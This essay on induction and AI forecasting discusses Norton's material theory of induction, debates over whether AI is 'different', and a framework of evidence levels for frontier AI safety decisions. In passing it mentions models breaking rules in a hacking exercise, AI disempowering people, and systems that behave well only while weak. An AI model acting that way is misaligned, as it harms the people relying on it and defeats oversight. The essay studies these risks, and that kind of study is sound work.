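Strong rejection of precedents leads to skepticism about induction. Someone who rejects all precedents can't use how often a model broke a rule yesterday to predict what the same model, with the same weights, will do today. They can't even trust the record of yesterday's test, because that assumes computer disks preserve stored data. Nor can they rely on Landauer's limit or the speed of light, since physicists learned both from past observations.

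Someone who rejects all precedents is left with only logic, mathematics and definitions. They can keep the theorems about power, but they have no reason to think that the theorems apply to any machine, or to fear an advanced AI more than an ordinary household appliance.

Rejecting all precedents even removes the usual reason for rejecting them. People predict that advanced AI will be unlike anything before it because of what they have seen of AI and other technologies. If no past observation counts as evidence, they have no more reason to expect AI to be different than to expect it to be the same.

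### Norton's reply to Hume

Norton thinks Hume's problem arises because philosophers look for a universal rule of induction, such as "some A's are B, so all A's are B". In *A material dissolution of the problem of induction* (Norton, 2014), he considers the inference from some samples of bismuth melting at 271°C to all of them doing so. This inference is good, but an inference of exactly the same form about wax is bad. The difference is that bismuth is a chemical element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties because their atoms are of the same type and have the same arrangement, while "wax" covers many different mixtures.

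On this view, particular facts justify inductions, and those facts differ from subject to subject. Norton (2022), in *A Material Defense of Inductive Inference*, asks what comes after 1, 3, 5, 7. If these are odd numbers, the answer is 9. If they are the odd primes with 1 added, it is 11, and if they are the first decimal digits of 359/2645, it is 2. The numbers alone don't favor any of these answers.

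The same numbers appear in Galileo's law of fall. A body falling freely from rest covers distances in the ratio 1 to 3 to 5 to 7 in successive equal intervals of time. The ratio is the same whether the interval is a second or a pulse beat. If we double the interval, the first three distances are 1 + 3 = 4, 5 + 7 = 12 and 9 + 11 = 20, which are again in the ratio 1 to 3 to 5. The prime-number version gives 4, 12 and 24, so its ratio changes with the interval.

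Norton points out that this fact rules out almost every other law. If the ratio can't depend on the interval, the distance covered in interval *t* must be proportional to

*t*ᵖ − (*t* − 1)ᵖ

for some positive number *p*. The second distance is three times the first, so 2ᵖ − 1 = 3 and *p* = 2. Given the right background fact, two measurements are enough to determine the whole law. The two success rates that OpenAI published for its agents fit at least four curves, because nobody knows a comparable fact about AI progress.

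If Norton is right, doubt about one subject need not spread to others. Wax melts at various temperatures, but that is no reason to doubt the melting point of bismuth. Similarly, deciding that apes are a bad guide to AI is no reason to doubt physics. Doubt does spread between subjects that support each other. Norton notes that someone who doubts evolution must eventually question parts of geology and the chemistry used to date rocks. But the conservation of energy doesn't depend on the Industrial Revolution's effect on economic growth, so a person can reject that effect as a guide to AI and still accept the conservation of energy.

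### The facts need support too

We know only through other inductions that elements are uniform, and those inductions depend on further facts. Skeels's *A Tale of Two Nortons* discusses the philosopher Thomas Kelly's version of this objection, in which someone has made many observations but no inductions. To make their first induction, they need to know a general fact that justifies it, and they don't know any.

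Norton replies that they can adopt the general fact as a hypothesis and look for support later. In a mature science, results support one another like the stones of an arch. For instance, astronomers use Newton's law of gravity to fit an ellipse to the observed positions of Venus, and the planets' elliptical orbits also support Newton's law. Norton accepts that this is circular, but argues that such circles are harmless unless they produce a contradiction or leave the answer undecided. Crystal gazing has the second problem, because any number of rival methods could be used to support themselves in the same way.

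Skeels finds two theories in Norton's work and thinks both fail. In the first, a fact justifies an induction even if nobody knows the fact. That would end the regress, but a defender of universal rules could say the same about those rules, and it wouldn't help anyone decide which inductions to make. In the second, people must know the fact, and they know it because it fits with the rest of their beliefs. But beliefs fit together partly because of inductive support, which the theory was supposed to justify. Norton answers that Skeels invented the second theory, and that his own is about which claims support which, not about what people believe.

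That answer isn't enough for someone who has to make a decision about AI, because even if an undiscovered fact about intelligence might make the gorilla comparison a good induction, nobody can rely on a fact they have no reason to believe. Still, Hume's problem applies to every induction, so it can't be a reason to trust one more than another. Even without solving it, we can compare how well supported the facts behind two inductions are.

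### Keeping physics without the history of technology

One way to compare them is by the number and variety of cases in which people have tested a regularity. In a popular lecture in the winter of 1862–63, the physicist Hermann Helmholtz reviewed the evidence for the conservation of energy, which included falling weights, springs, gunpowder, steam engines, chemical reactions and batteries, all of which gave the same result.

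An induction is also stronger when someone knows the mechanism behind the regularity, as chemists do for the melting point of bismuth, and when the regularity has held under changed conditions. The table applies these standards to four regularities used in arguments about AI.

| Regularity | Tested cases | Known mechanism | Stability under change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy is conserved | Experiments across the physical sciences | Follows from the equations of several theories | Survived special relativity and quantum theory |
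| AI time horizons double about every seven months | Successive models since 2019 | In part: computing power, data and better methods | Doubling became faster in recent years |
| Economic growth jumps to a faster rate | About four jumps, all on one planet | Disputed | Unknown |
| More intelligent species displace others | Humans, but apparently not other great apes | Disputed | Seems to fail for the other great apes |

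These standards give a principled reason to keep physics and drop the last two rows. But they are a matter of degree, and evidence from AI doesn't always meet them better than evidence from elsewhere. The rates of misconduct in Anthropic's hacking exercise come from AI itself, but they changed too erratically from one model to the next to meet the standard of stability. A regularity from the history of technology could be more stable.

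Anyone who wants to discard the whole history of technology needs a further argument. The best one available extends Yudkowsky's point about Moore's law from engineers to buyers and governments, since advanced AI could take over some of their roles too. This gives us good reason to distrust past rates of invention once AI does the inventing, but weaker reason to ignore how long hospitals took to adopt earlier software if people still run the hospitals.

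### Can anything refute the claim that AI is different?

In *But AI is Different*, AgentMa (2026) argues that many people who worry about AI protect their view from all evidence. If someone points out that people have controlled coerced populations for millennia, they answer that superintelligence would be more capable and more alien. If someone says that a shortage of computing power will slow AI's improvement, they answer that a smarter system would find a way around it. AgentMa calls the premise behind these answers self-sealing, because past cases are dismissed on the grounds that AI is different, and present systems on the grounds that they aren't yet superintelligent. AgentMa thinks this is why well-informed people with the same facts can put the risk at 0.01 or 0.5.

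The criticism is fair when the claimed difference between advanced AI and its precedents is vague. If "enough intelligence" can overcome any obstacle a critic raises, no obstacle can count as evidence against the claim. A specific difference is easier to test. In May 2026, AgentMa wrote that current systems showed no recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. By November, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. That falls well short of AI improving itself without people, but it is some evidence for recursive self-improvement, and a finding of no speedup would have been evidence against it.

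AgentMa also argues that historians still disagree about what ended slavery, even with full archives, so armchair predictions about an unprecedented system should be even less reliable. AgentMa adds that philosophical arguments of this kind have a poor forecasting record. This claim appeals to a reference class, so someone who rejects precedents won't accept it. Someone who accepts them would want to know how many such arguments failed, but AgentMa doesn't list the arguments or count the failures.

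In a reply to AgentMa, Vivek S agrees that the history of other technologies is a good guide to how AI will spread through the economy. But Vivek S doesn't think AI will fail to automate all intellectual work just because electricity and television didn't, since AI has a much clearer mechanism for doing so. On whether AI will disempower people, Vivek S sees no good alternative to conceptual analysis, and concludes that no approach is especially good.

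This defense is modest, since the best available method may still be a poor one. Conceptual analysis can expose a bad inference or an unsupported premise, as it did with the claim that a better planner always wins, but it can't supply the missing fact about how training works.

In another reply, on the Substack version of *But AI is Different*, Luci, who claims to be an autonomous AI agent, argues that the difficulty of prediction also undermines the claim that AI is relevantly like past cases. Both sides should therefore be very uncertain, which seems right. Luci then infers that people should be cautious because the stakes are so uneven, but uncertainty alone doesn't justify caution, because a cautious policy could also turn out badly.

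### Evidence about a system that doesn't exist

Engineers often have to judge systems they can't yet test. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of access to evidence.

| Level | The system | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exists, and people can test it directly | Measurements of the system |
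| 2 | Exists, but nobody can test it exhaustively | Partial tests and experience with similar systems |
| 3 | Doesn't exist yet, but is of a known kind | Predecessors, tests of components and mature theory |
| 4 | Is unlike anything before it | Analogies, base rates from comparable transitions, and theoretical argument |

They put the superintelligence described in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at the fourth level, where they call the evidence "weak and contested chains, but not absent". Nobody can check the conclusion or the argument against experience, so people have to judge the quality of the reasoning and of the process that led to agreement.

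Two of the three kinds of evidence at that level, analogies and base rates, are precedents. Someone who rejects them is left with theoretical argument and must find other support for the theories. Barrett and colleagues, for example, accept that AI's capabilities have grown with computing power and data, but question whether this will continue all the way to superintelligence.

Much depends on whether advanced AI belongs at the third level or the fourth, a question close to the dispute between weak and middle rejection. Regulators already make very high-stakes decisions at the third level. Licensing authorities assess designs that nobody has built, using earlier designs, tested parts and established theory. A similar method could work for advanced AI if it is a later version of today's systems. If it differs in kind, today's systems would not count as earlier designs for this purpose.

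Barrett and colleagues advise developers at the third and fourth levels to move to the second by taking steps that increase understanding, such as deploying a system gradually. They tried their approach on a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its code. The team couldn't make a convincing safety case for using the agent across the company, so they narrowed the decision to whether to invest in better controls and gather more evidence.

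Gradual steps help only if each one is safe enough to take and informative about the next. If a system behaves well while it has little power, developers still need a reason to think it will behave the same way when it has more. Further observation of the weak system may not provide that reason.
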